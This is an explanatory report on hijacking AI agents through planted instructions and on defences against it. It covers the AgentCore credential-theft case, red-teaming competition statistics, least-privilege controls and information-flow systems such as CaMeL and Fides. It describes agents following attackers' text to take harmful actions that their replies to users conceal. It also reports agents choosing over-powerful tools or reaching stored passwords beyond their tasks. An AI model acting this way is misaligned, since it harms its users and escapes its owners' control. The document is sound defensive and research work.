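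This was dangerous because the agent could write to its own memory without anyone checking, and could also send email. Recognising the attack did not protect the user, because a copy of it remained in a place the agent trusted.

Amazon's cloud business sells AgentCore, a platform on which companies run their agents. In October 2026, ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* described how Zenity Labs took over every AgentCore agent in one customer account and region. The researchers got a publicly accessible agent with a web tool to query an internal address that issues temporary credentials, and to reveal what it received. Because of the platform's default role, they could use those credentials to read, change and delete all the other agents in that account and region. They could download the agents' code, read private conversations and alter the agents' long-term memory.

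Only the first step of the attack depended on fooling a model. Once the researchers had the credentials, they no longer needed the hijacked agent, and the rest of the attack was credential theft. A default role that gave each agent access only to its own files would have limited the damage to the hijacked agent.

Claude Code had a similar problem on a single machine. In *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, Constantin (2026) reports that a researcher hijacked it by asking it to summarise a web page. It ran the attacker's code up to 80% of the time, even though summarising a page doesn't require permission to run programs. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed. Such disclosures have become common. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July.

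### How often hijacking succeeds

The largest public measurements come from competitions run by Gray Swan, a security company. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long contest in which participants launched 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks, or about 3.3%, succeeded.

A later competition focused on hijacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's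 Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, helped design the analysis. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI stresses that participants hijacked every model at least once and that the differences between models did not simply follow their capability.

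These figures don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A stranger sending an email would have neither advantage. But participants had only one turn to fool the agent. Even against Opus 4.5, which resisted 99.5% of attempts, they found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results.

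One family of near-identical attack texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time against the other models, while attacks that worked on weak models rarely succeeded against strong ones. Dziemian and colleagues think this suggests that the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions.

Vendors have since begun to publish attack success rates by number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives these rates from a Gray Swan benchmark that used especially strong attacks. VentureBeat reports figures for Opus 4.6 from its February 2026 system card, the safety report published with the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers a later Claude model.

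The strongest automated attack comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents work together on each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and a leaderboard of their best attempts, and together could test up to 320 texts on the target.

| Target and setting | Attempts allowed | Attacker's success rate |
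|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks from Gray Swan | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, browsing, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, attacked by 16 copies of itself | 150 / 320 | 13% / 34% |

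The tests differ too much to rank the models, but they show that results depend strongly on the task. Opus 4.6 was never beaten in one setting and failed most of the time in another.

The attacker's strength matters as much. When Kurakin and colleagues used weaker Gemini models as attackers, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all or nearly all scenarios for 150 attempts. It became vulnerable only when the attacker was as capable as it was. When Argon was the attacker, it broke each of three leading open-weight models (models anyone can download) in 99 of 100 scenarios. A model that looks secure today may therefore look less secure once attackers have access to more capable models.

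The Google experiment tested whether a model would follow an attacker's planted instructions to do something harmless but irrelevant, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a task about booking a tutor. A model might follow that instruction and still refuse one to steal passwords. The researchers also switched off Google's defences outside the model, so a deployed product may do better. However, they note that attackers could combine steps that each look innocent into something harmful.

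Anthropic's most recent figures, in its September 2026 system card, come from a different kind of test, which uses a fixed set of 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. Gray Swan selected the attacks from its competitions, choosing those that worked on several models. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its most robust model yet on this benchmark. But nobody adapted the attacks to Fable 5.1, so the test can't show what a persistent attacker would achieve.

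Progress has not been steady either. Researchers quoted in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* say that Mythos 5 and its safeguards became less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic reported this under a reassuring headline without drawing attention to it.

### Why a low success rate is not enough

A 1% success rate sounds safe. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* gives that figure for a test against an attacker who combined several known techniques, and describes it as a meaningful risk. The reason is that attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

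1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An attacker who sends 300 emails, which costs almost nothing, therefore has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Independence means that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next, which is rarely true. Sending the same text to the same agent again may produce the same refusal. Some tasks are also much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, a 1% average success rate could mean that attacks always work on one agent in a hundred and never on the rest. An attacker who made three hundred attempts on a randomly chosen agent would then have only a 1% chance of any success.

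For Opus 4.5, each attempt had a 4.7% chance of success. The formula therefore predicts a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so the formula was close for ten attempts but considerably overstated the risk for a hundred.

Attackers' learning has the opposite effect. In the Google test, the attackers broke Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts. Had they continued at that pace, they would have broken it in about 26% by the 320th attempt. They reached 34%, which suggests that they improved, although with only 100 scenarios the gap amounts to eight cases. The formula also leaves out the defender's response. A firm that notices the first twenty hostile emails can block the sender or switch off the agent.

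An attacker who doesn't care which firm they compromise has an easier time because, as Anthropic observes, the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. At an average success rate of 1%, an email sent to 300 agents will hijack three of them on average, whether or not the results are independent.

### Whether training and filters are enough

Vendors try to stop hijacking by training the model to ignore planted instructions and by putting filters around it. Claude Code, for example, scans what its tools return before the model acts on it, and a separate classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. An attack has to get past both layers. If each missed 5% of attacks and their misses were unrelated, 0.25% would get through.

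In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting the public to email his OpenClaw agent and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, in several languages and with some sophisticated methods, but none got the secret. The agent ran on Opus 4.6 with only a short set of security instructions. If every email had had the same chance of success, zero successes in 6,000 emails would make a success rate above about 0.05% unlikely.

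The attacks in the experiment were still easier for the agent to resist than real ones would be. Irarrázaval had told the agent not to reply to emails, so attackers learned little from their failures, and after about 500 emails the agent noted in its memory that this was probably a security exercise. He also found that obvious attacks made it suspicious of later emails in the same batch, so he changed the setup to process each email separately. In real use, an accounts agent might meet one planted instruction among thousands of genuine invoices. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that anyone can hijack any agent with a clever email, and Irarrázaval was less worried after the experiment than before.

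Those who want limits outside the model reply that defences of this kind have looked strong before. Kurakin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked twelve well-known defences with texts adapted to each one. Attack success rates rose from nearly zero to over 90%. An attacker who can test a text against the whole product will look for wording that beats both the model and the filters, so their failures won't be independent. In the Opus 4.6 figures, safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which is an improvement but far from a solution.

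If the bank sets a fixed limit and refuses every payee who is not on the approved list, the fraudster's thousandth invoice has no better chance than the first, and a more capable attacking model doesn't help. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from steering them. Kurakin and colleagues also conclude that vendors should not rely on hardening the model alone. Both groups include employees of companies that sell these models and would profit from a fix inside the model, which makes their agreement more persuasive. OpenAI also said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

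For money, credentials and anything else that is hard to undo, this argument seems to me the stronger one.

An agent's resistance to takeover can change when the attacker or the firm adopts a new model. A payee list doesn't change with the model, but the firm or its supplier has to make it strict, as the AgentCore case shows.

Limits outside the model also have a gap, because an agent needs permission to take many actions that can cause harm. In one competition scenario, the user asked an agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker aimed to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An agent that sorts mail needs permission to do both. If a planted instruction makes the office agent hide a supplier's final demand in this way, every permission check passes and the firm misses the deadline. Preventing that depends on the model recognising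 that the instruction came from a stranger, or on controls that track the instruction's source.

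## Giving an agent only the permissions its task needs

A list of approved payees stops fake invoices no matter how many the fraudster sends, but someone has to write the list before the agent starts work. This is harder than it is for a payroll program, because nobody can specify an agent's steps in advance.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store their code. A user asks it to summarise the open issues in one project, which takes two read-only tools. If the user connected it with a classic GitHub access token, the assistant may have about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, for every project the user can access. A token that allowed only what the summary needs would block the user's next request, to fix a broken build, because that involves writing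 code.

People can grant too many permissions even when they know a task's steps in advance. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, whose steps people had written down, in which 99.8% held more permissions than they needed. Some of the excess comes from people's reluctance to do fiddly work. Agents are harder to restrict, even for diligent people, because their steps may not be known in advance.

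*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also lists several levels at which an agent's access can be limited: the tools it can see, whether the current step needs the tool it picked, the arguments it passes, the amount of data returned, and the authority it hands to a sub-agent. The office agent, for example, needs a payment tool but not the freedom to enter any payee. Granting too little access is also a failure. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026), a study of how the design of permission screens influences agents, counts refusing access that a task requires as a departure from least privilege, because the minimum has to be enough to do the job.

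### Choosing a plan that needs less

One way to cut an agent's permissions is to remove those its plan does not use, and another is to choose a different plan. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan, because an intrusive plan may need every permission requested for it.

The office agent could prepare the weekly report on what the firm owes by adding up the figures on the firm's own computer, or by sending the ledger to an outside analysis service. The second plan can't work without permission to disclose the ledger. A control that only removes permissions a plan doesn't need would therefore accept the disclosure as necessary, even though the agent could prepare the report without it.

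Zhou and Zhang express the better goal as a condition. Choose a plan

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

Here g is the goal, and Π_q(g) is the set of plans whose results would meet a quality threshold q. A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and G is the set in the current grant. In words, look among the plans that are good enough for one that the agent already has permission to carry out. For the report, the sets might be

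A(local) = {read the ledger, write the report}

A(hosted) = {read the ledger, send the ledger to the service, write the report}

G = {read the ledger, read the invoices, write the report}

The local plan lies inside G. The hosted plan does not, because the grant contains no permission to send the ledger anywhere.

Now suppose the finance manager also wants a cash-flow forecast that only the outside service can produce. The local plan is no longer good enough, so it drops out of Π_q(g), and every remaining plan needs permissions the agent hasn't been granted. The agent can then request permission to send the ledger, offer a report without the forecast, or ask the clerk whether including the forecast matters more than keeping the ledger in-house. Whoever decides how good the report must be also decides, perhaps without noticing, how much authority the agent will ask for.

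Sometimes no plan is clearly the least intrusive. One may read sensitive files locally while another sends less sensitive ones outside. Even for a fixed task, a service's published permissions may offer several minimal sets. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found more than one minimal set for about 30 to 33% of test tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and for 3.2% of those on Google's interface. The competing sets always allowed different operations, so somebody has to judge which exposure is worse. Microsoft's own sensitivity scale doesn't settle such choices, since it gives the same level to a grant that reaches 11 endpoints (the addresses at which software requests operations) and one that reaches 355.

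Agents that can choose their own tools often pick ones more powerful than the task requires. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 544 scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could all finish the task, three of them far more powerful than necessary. For example, an agent could record an employee's new manager through the personnel system, or write directly to the database and bypass the personnel system's checks. The first call to each of the three less powerful tools failed with a temporary error, but a second call would have worked.

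The researchers then labelled every tool with its level of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. The labels cut premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half, while labels in the same format that described response times did not help. But on most models, the privilege labels mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until each ordinary tool had failed once. Adding an instruction to follow least privilege worked better. In the best configuration, agents finished 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. They still failed almost half the tasks or finished them with a powerful tool they didn't need, even though nobody was attacking them. Telling an agent about privilege takes little effort and is worth doing, but something outside the model has to enforce the limit.

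### Rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts that check between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. A rule for the office agent might allow a payment if the payee is on the approved list and the amount is at most £2,000. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an error so that the agent can try something else. Ordinary code does the checking, so the wording of an email has no effect on it.

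Writing rules for every task by hand would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's request before the agent has read anything from outside. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old policy P with the new policy P′. If

Allowed(P′) ⊆ Allowed(P)

the new policy permits no call that the old one refused, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink.

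Progent relies on the user's request, the tool descriptions, and whoever approves expanded permissions being trustworthy. Shi and colleagues tested it on two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo covers banking, the messaging service Slack, travel and office work, and ASB covers ten other settings.

| Test | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
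|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, agent running on GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| The same, with the first policy never updated | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| ASB, agent running on GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, with at most a marginal loss when nobody was attacking. They give no figures for added time or cost, although drafting and revising the rules takes extra model calls.

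In the main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's comparison therefore never blocked anything, and attack success fell to 1.0% because the model wrote good rules. That is encouraging about the model, but it does not guarantee protection. Denying all expansions lowered attack success slightly further. A human reviewer brought it to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients or accept a malicious address, and that assumption largely explains the zero. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a real reviewer would at least not have to check them constantly.

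Shi and colleagues also left out two AgentDojo attacks in which planted text steers the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Permission to book hotels covers that hotel too, so no permission rule will block the booking.

### Permissions on resources, and permissions fitted to a plan

A rule that restricts one tool doesn't restrict another tool that reaches the same data. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the data instead. A user might grant read access to the calendar for June 2026. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the calendar application translates the call and its arguments into the permissions it needs. AC4A refuses the call if the permissions the user has granted don't cover all of them. For agents that work through a browser, it hides the protected parts of the page before the agent sees them.

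In a flight-booking demonstration, the agent could read the user's calendar for June but not July, and could not add events to either month. It could search for flights but could book one only after the user gave permission for that flight, and even then it could not read the credit card details. The same permissions applied whether the agent used the applications' programming interfaces or their web pages.

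AC4A relies on the application's translation being correct. If the function reports that an operation needs only January when the operation reads until mid-February, AC4A allows access to the extra weeks. On a web page, anything unmapped stays visible, and a redesign can break the mapping. AC4A also can't directly express a condition such as "under $200", so the office agent's payment limit would need a workaround. Sharma and Grossman show the system working in two case studies but don't measure attack success, lost work or added time.

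In *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), the agent submits the operations it plans to perform, and a solver finds the smallest set of the service's existing permissions that covers them, with size measured by how many operations each permission unlocks. Picking the narrowest permission for each operation separately can unlock more operations than necessary. Suppose a plan needs operations a and b. One permission unlocks a and d, another unlocks b and e, and a broader one unlocks a, b and c. The two narrower permissions together unlock four operations, while the broader one unlocks three.

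The user then approves the permissions, and MiniScope checks every call against them. It also holds the real credentials, so the agent never sees them. If a planted instruction adds "delete this email" to the plan, the user sees a new request for permission to delete. The design assumes that the services' documentation and behaviour and the user's answers can be trusted. MiniScope also accepts whatever plan it is given, so if the office agent submits the plan that sends the ledger outside, MiniScope will work out the minimum permissions for sending it.

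In tests on generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, MiniScope added 1 to 6% to task time. Zhu and colleagues also asked language models to pick the permissions. Commercial models found the minimum 70 to 83% of the time and open ones 20 to 34%, which is a reason to be cautious about systems that rely on a model to set its own limits. Using the solver, the researchers also found that six of the connectors linking ChatGPT and Claude to other services requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and it could modify and delete mail although its interface advertised only reading.

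Zhu and colleagues estimated the burden on users by simulating three months of requests to a Gmail agent. Confirmation rates ran from 18% to 60%, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. They did not measure how often attacks succeed.

### Sandboxes

Checks on tool calls miss what happens inside a tool. An agent that can run a program can make that program open files or contact websites without making another tool call. A sandbox limits which files the running program can open, which processes it can start and which network addresses it can reach. Zhou and Zhang describe several designs, including AgentBound, which confines the programs that supply an agent's tools, and ceLLMate, which intercepts the web requests that a browser agent makes. Another, ZTAC, works out which object a name refers to before deciding whether to allow an operation, then checks that the operation reaches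 that same object. This stops an attacker from reaching another file by pointing an approved file name at it.

How well a sandbox confines an agent depends on what people put inside it and what they let it contact. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, ran a GPT-5.1 agent ten times in each of four scenarios without protections. In the scenario with passwords stored in its working environment, the agent accessed them every time. It followed instructions planted in files in nine runs out of ten, and in four out of ten it used a command line where simple file tools would have been enough. The test is small, and Goel built the scenarios to bring out these risks. Goel also describes a gap that a sandbox can't close, since a confined coding agent may have permission to start a company's automated build system, which runs outside the sandbox with passwords for the live product.

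The four controls differ most plainly when planted text asks the office agent to email the supplier list to a stranger.

| Control | What it checks, and where | What it must trust | The email to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Tool names and arguments, between the agent and its tools | The user's request, the rules and the approver | Refused if a rule fixes the recipient |
| AC4A | Permissions on data and actions, before a call or page reaches the agent's application | The application's mapping and the user's grants | Refused if the mapping includes recipients |
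| MiniScope | The service's own permissions, before each call reaches the service | The service's documentation and behaviour, and the user's approvals | Sent if the agent may send mail at all |
| Sandbox | Files, processes and network traffic, at the operating system or browser | The sandbox's rules and every service it can reach | Sent if the agent may contact the mail server, unless the sandbox also inspects messages |

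### How a correct policy gets lost

Software may enforce a user's precise decision too loosely. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The system correctly records both the content and the recipient, but then issues a credential for the mail service, which supports only a general permission to send mail. A document containing an instruction to copy in Bob misleads the agent into sending him the summary. The mail service delivers the message because the credential is genuine. Bob therefore receives a summary the user never agreed to send him, even though each part of the system applied its own rule correctly.

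For a policy to survive, everything the working system permits must be something the approved policy permits. In symbols,

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is every effect those controls would allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, so a technical request to a mail server becomes "send S to Bob". ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy allows, which here contains only "send S to Alice". The general credential also allows "send S to Bob", so the condition fails even if the agent never writes to Bob. A test that only checks what the agent does could miss this fault.

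Real systems have this gap. Zhu and colleagues note that Slack's standard permission for sending a message typically covers every user in the workspace, so even if MiniScope finds the smallest available permission, the agent can still message anyone there. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found a similar gap. The frameworks had settings that limit which tools an agent can use (the "capability gates" of the title), but by default they did not authorise each call separately.

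Some part of the system has to restore the missing restriction. The mail service could check the recipient and content, or a control such as Progent could check them before the request leaves. Zhou and Zhang also propose effect contracts, which describe the data a tool may access, where it may send them and what it may change. A contract that leaves out an effect lets unauthorised actions through, and one that lists effects the tool can't produce blocks legitimate work. Somebody must also keep the contract current, since a tool can start forwarding data to another company while its name and arguments stay the same.

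The inclusion condition works in one direction only. A mail service that refuses every message satisfies it perfectly.

### Whether tight permissions make agents useless

People give agents broad access because they find narrow access inconvenient, and the evidence partly supports this view. A Gmail agent that stops for confirmation on 60% of requests saves its user little effort. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should judge access controls by the false refusals, user effort and delay they cause as well as by the attacks they stop, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria for doing so.

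Crude limits do more damage than precise ones. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a filter that removed whole tools before the agent started. The filter blocked more useful work and let more attacks through, because it could only remove the email tool or leave it open to any recipient. A rule on the recipient lets the agent keep the tool but email only approved addresses. For a task such as paying known suppliers, tight permissions may prevent almost no useful work.

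Permissions are harder to set when a task's needs emerge during the work. For these tasks, Zhou and Zhang suggest granting permissions in stages. The agent first gets limited access to look around, then searches for a plan that works within those permissions. If it needs more access, it must request it, and that request is decided separately. The office agent might see the names of the contract folders before the clerk decides whether it may open one.

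Looking around also exposes the agent to other people's text, and the text that reveals what a task needs can also contain an attacker's request for more permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a harness for coding agents that avoids this problem by predicting what the task needs and setting a limit on permissions before the agent reads any of the project's files. The prediction is safe from planted instructions, but it can't account for anything the files would have revealed. In tests by Shi and colleagues, agents whose first policy never changed completed less useful work than agents whose policies could expand.

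Permissions granted in stages also tend to accumulate. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call correctly from removing a permission once the agent has finished with it. AC4A, for instance, keeps a permission until somebody deletes it. An agent allowed to change one appointment may later be able to delete a different one scheduled for the same day.

Parkinson and colleagues propose an elastic scheme meant to let an agent's authority grow and then shrink again. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can add more, up to a limit its owner sets. Each added permission expires, and while it lasts it draws on a budget that refills over time. Stronger permissions use more of the budget, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The agent sees these weights when it plans, so it can choose an approach that uses less of the budget or give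 up permissions it no longer needs.

Prices also rise as the agent approaches a combination that the organisation forbids. One such rule says that a single session must never combine untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. The price multiplier is

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the forbidden combination already present. With one of the three elements, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two it is 3. With all three the formula would divide by zero, and the system refuses the request outright, whatever budget remains. An element stays on the session's record after the permission expires, because the model may still have what it read in its context.

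Parkinson and colleagues offer this as a proposal and leave open how well it would work. An agent has no inherent reason to save its budget, and the experiment with labelled tools suggests that many models would respond only partly to prices. The prices also reflect administrators' judgement about which actions to discourage, rather than a measured probability of harm.

The office agent reads strangers' invoices, consults the ledger and pays bills, a combination the rule forbids, so the firm would have to split the job. One session would read the invoices, and another, which never sees the mail, would make the payments. The clerk would have to start the payment session, since any sub-agent that the first session creates inherits its record. The payee and the amount must still pass from one session to the other, and Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can't follow data handed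 to an unrelated principal. A fraudster's account number would therefore reach the payment session along with the genuine ones unless the bank's approved list caught it or the firm could track where each number came from.

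## Controlling how information moves through an agent

The office agent needs to read the supplier list to check payees and send mail to answer suppliers' questions. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent mail the list to a stranger. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on defending agents in companies, points out that a sandbox that permits mail doesn't prevent this. A rule on recipients helps, but it treats a message containing the whole list the same as one containing a payment date.

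Information-flow control attaches restrictions to data as well as to tools. The restrictions stay with the data when an agent copies, summarises or combines it, and software outside the model checks those restrictions before a tool runs.

### Labels, and ways to relax them

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data. An integrity label records who could have written it, and therefore how far to trust it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a paper from Microsoft, explain how labels combine. If z is derived from x and y, then

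readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Suppose the clerk and the finance manager may read both the ledger and a contract, while the auditor may read only the ledger and the firm's solicitor only the contract. A report that draws on both documents may go only to the clerk and the finance manager. For integrity, the system instead combines the contributors to both documents, because any of them could have corrupted the report. Many systems simplify integrity to "trusted" and "untrusted", and treat anything that depends on untrusted data as untrusted.

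Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if trusted data alone led to it. The agent may send data out only if every recipient is permitted to read them. This second policy doesn't stop a stranger from hijacking the agent, but it limits where the hijacked agent can send the firm's data.

These rules would stop a lot of ordinary work if they had no exceptions. Endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, as when the clerk phones a new supplier and confirms the bank details it emailed. Declassification allows restricted data to be released, as when the finance manager approves sending this month's totals to the firm's bank. Both relax a rule, so it matters who may authorize them.

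### An invoice passes through CaMeL

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models, so that the model that chooses actions never reads untrusted text. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) adds labels to this design. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's three parts. A planner receives the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers.

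When the clerk asks the office agent to pay the week's invoices, the planner might write this before the agent has opened a single email:

```
messages = read_mail(folder="invoices", days=7)
for message in messages:
    bill = ask_quarantined("Find the account and amount", message)
    pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

In the invoice, the fraudster asks for the supplier list and a payment of £1,900 to an unfamiliar account. The quarantined model reads this and may be completely fooled. But its answer goes into the variable `bill`, which the planner never reads, and the program has no step that sends email, so the fraudster cannot get the list, however they word the request.

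The payment gets further, because the program does contain a payment. The fooled model can fill in the fraudster's account number and the £1,900. Just before the payment tool runs, the interpreter finds that both values came from a stranger's email and applies the firm's policy. Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample rule for sending money:

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every step, on every path through the program", and a tainted value is one that depends on untrusted data. The rule stops the fraudster, but it also stops every genuine payment, because the amounts the firm owes arrive in suppliers' emails. For the agent to be useful, the firm has to add an endorsement rule, which could accept an account number that matches the approved list and an amount that matches an order in the ledger. Genuine invoices would then pass without human involvement,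 but the fraudster's would still be blocked.

If the clerk had also asked for a receipt to go to each supplier, the planted text could have changed the address to the fraudster's. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses an altered recipient address to show what the tags are for. The fraudster might receive a receipt, but the interpreter would block the supplier list from being sent to that address because the list's tag doesn't include the fraudster as a reader.

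Nikolaou and colleagues add a checker to CaMeL that examines the program before the agent runs it or calls any tools. If the program could pay a large invoice before the finance manager approves it, the checker finds the path that allows this and returns it to the planner for repair.

### Fides and the planner's view

CaMeL's planner has to anticipate everything. Fides, built by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner work one step at a time and decides after each tool call what to show it. If a result is no more restricted than what the planner has already seen, Fides shows it. Otherwise, it stores the result in a variable and shows only the variable's name. For example, the planner might see an invoice's date but only a variable name for its text. It can still pass the variable to a tool or a quarantined model.

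The planner may also read the variable's contents, but everything it does afterwards then counts as influenced by untrusted data, so the policy blocks payments and other consequential actions. A less restrictive option is to ask the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email is an invoice. A true-or-false answer carries one bit of information, which is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy rule, instead of a person, may endorse it as a basis for action.

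Both systems trust the user, the planner's model and the tools, and assume that attackers control only outside data. They differ in how much they depend on policies. A CaMeL planner can't pick up new steps from an email, even if the firm has written no policies. A Fides planner can pick them up once it opens a variable, and then only the policy stops it from acting on them. Costa and colleagues found that no attacks on Fides succeeded with the policy checks on, but 21 did with them off, compared with 152 on an ordinary agent.

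The formal guarantees are narrower than "no prompt injection". CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data can choose among the branches already in the program but can't add any. Fides guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the firm's data that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the combined effect of the tool calls the agent makes. Then

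d₁ =_L d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

where =_L means "identical in everything public". Secrets can't be copied into public places, but the choice of tool calls can still give something away. If the office agent asks suppliers for more time only when the bank balance falls below £50,000, a supplier who knows this learns something about the balance from an email that never mentions it. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that would prevent such leaks, but it would forbid almost any outward action after the agent had read a secret.

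CaMeL has similar leaks. Its designers demonstrated two, one of which worked by triggering errors, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026). *Operationalizing CaMeL* attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose error handling makes information flows hard to analyse, and recommends a simpler, purpose-built language.

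### Tasks completed, attacks blocked and the cost

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its assumptions succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process and vendors charge for) as the undefended agent.

Other researchers confirm CaMeL's security but report much greater losses in task completion and efficiency than its designers did. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL's code and recorded no successes in 629 attacks, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In tests on small models, *CapLite* (2026) counted 20 successes in 13,935 attacks and 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured an average of 165 seconds per task on Gemini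 2.5 Flash, up from 11. All three papers propose rival defences, so their results may be biased against CaMeL, just as its designers' results may be biased in its favour. The choice of model probably matters too, since a planner that writes poor programs will fail at tasks even when there is no attack.

The loss of useful work with Fides varied widely by setting. These are the percentages of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

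| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent with labels and policy | Fides with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding data in variables recovered much of the performance lost under the policy, except on travel tasks, where GPT-4o handled the variables badly. Using o1, a stronger model, raised Fides's score on those tasks from 41% to 68%. Many of the banking failures were by design, because those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

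Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels behind the perfect security score were certain to be correct. A firm labelling its own mailbox doesn't know which attacks are coming, so its labels could be wrong.

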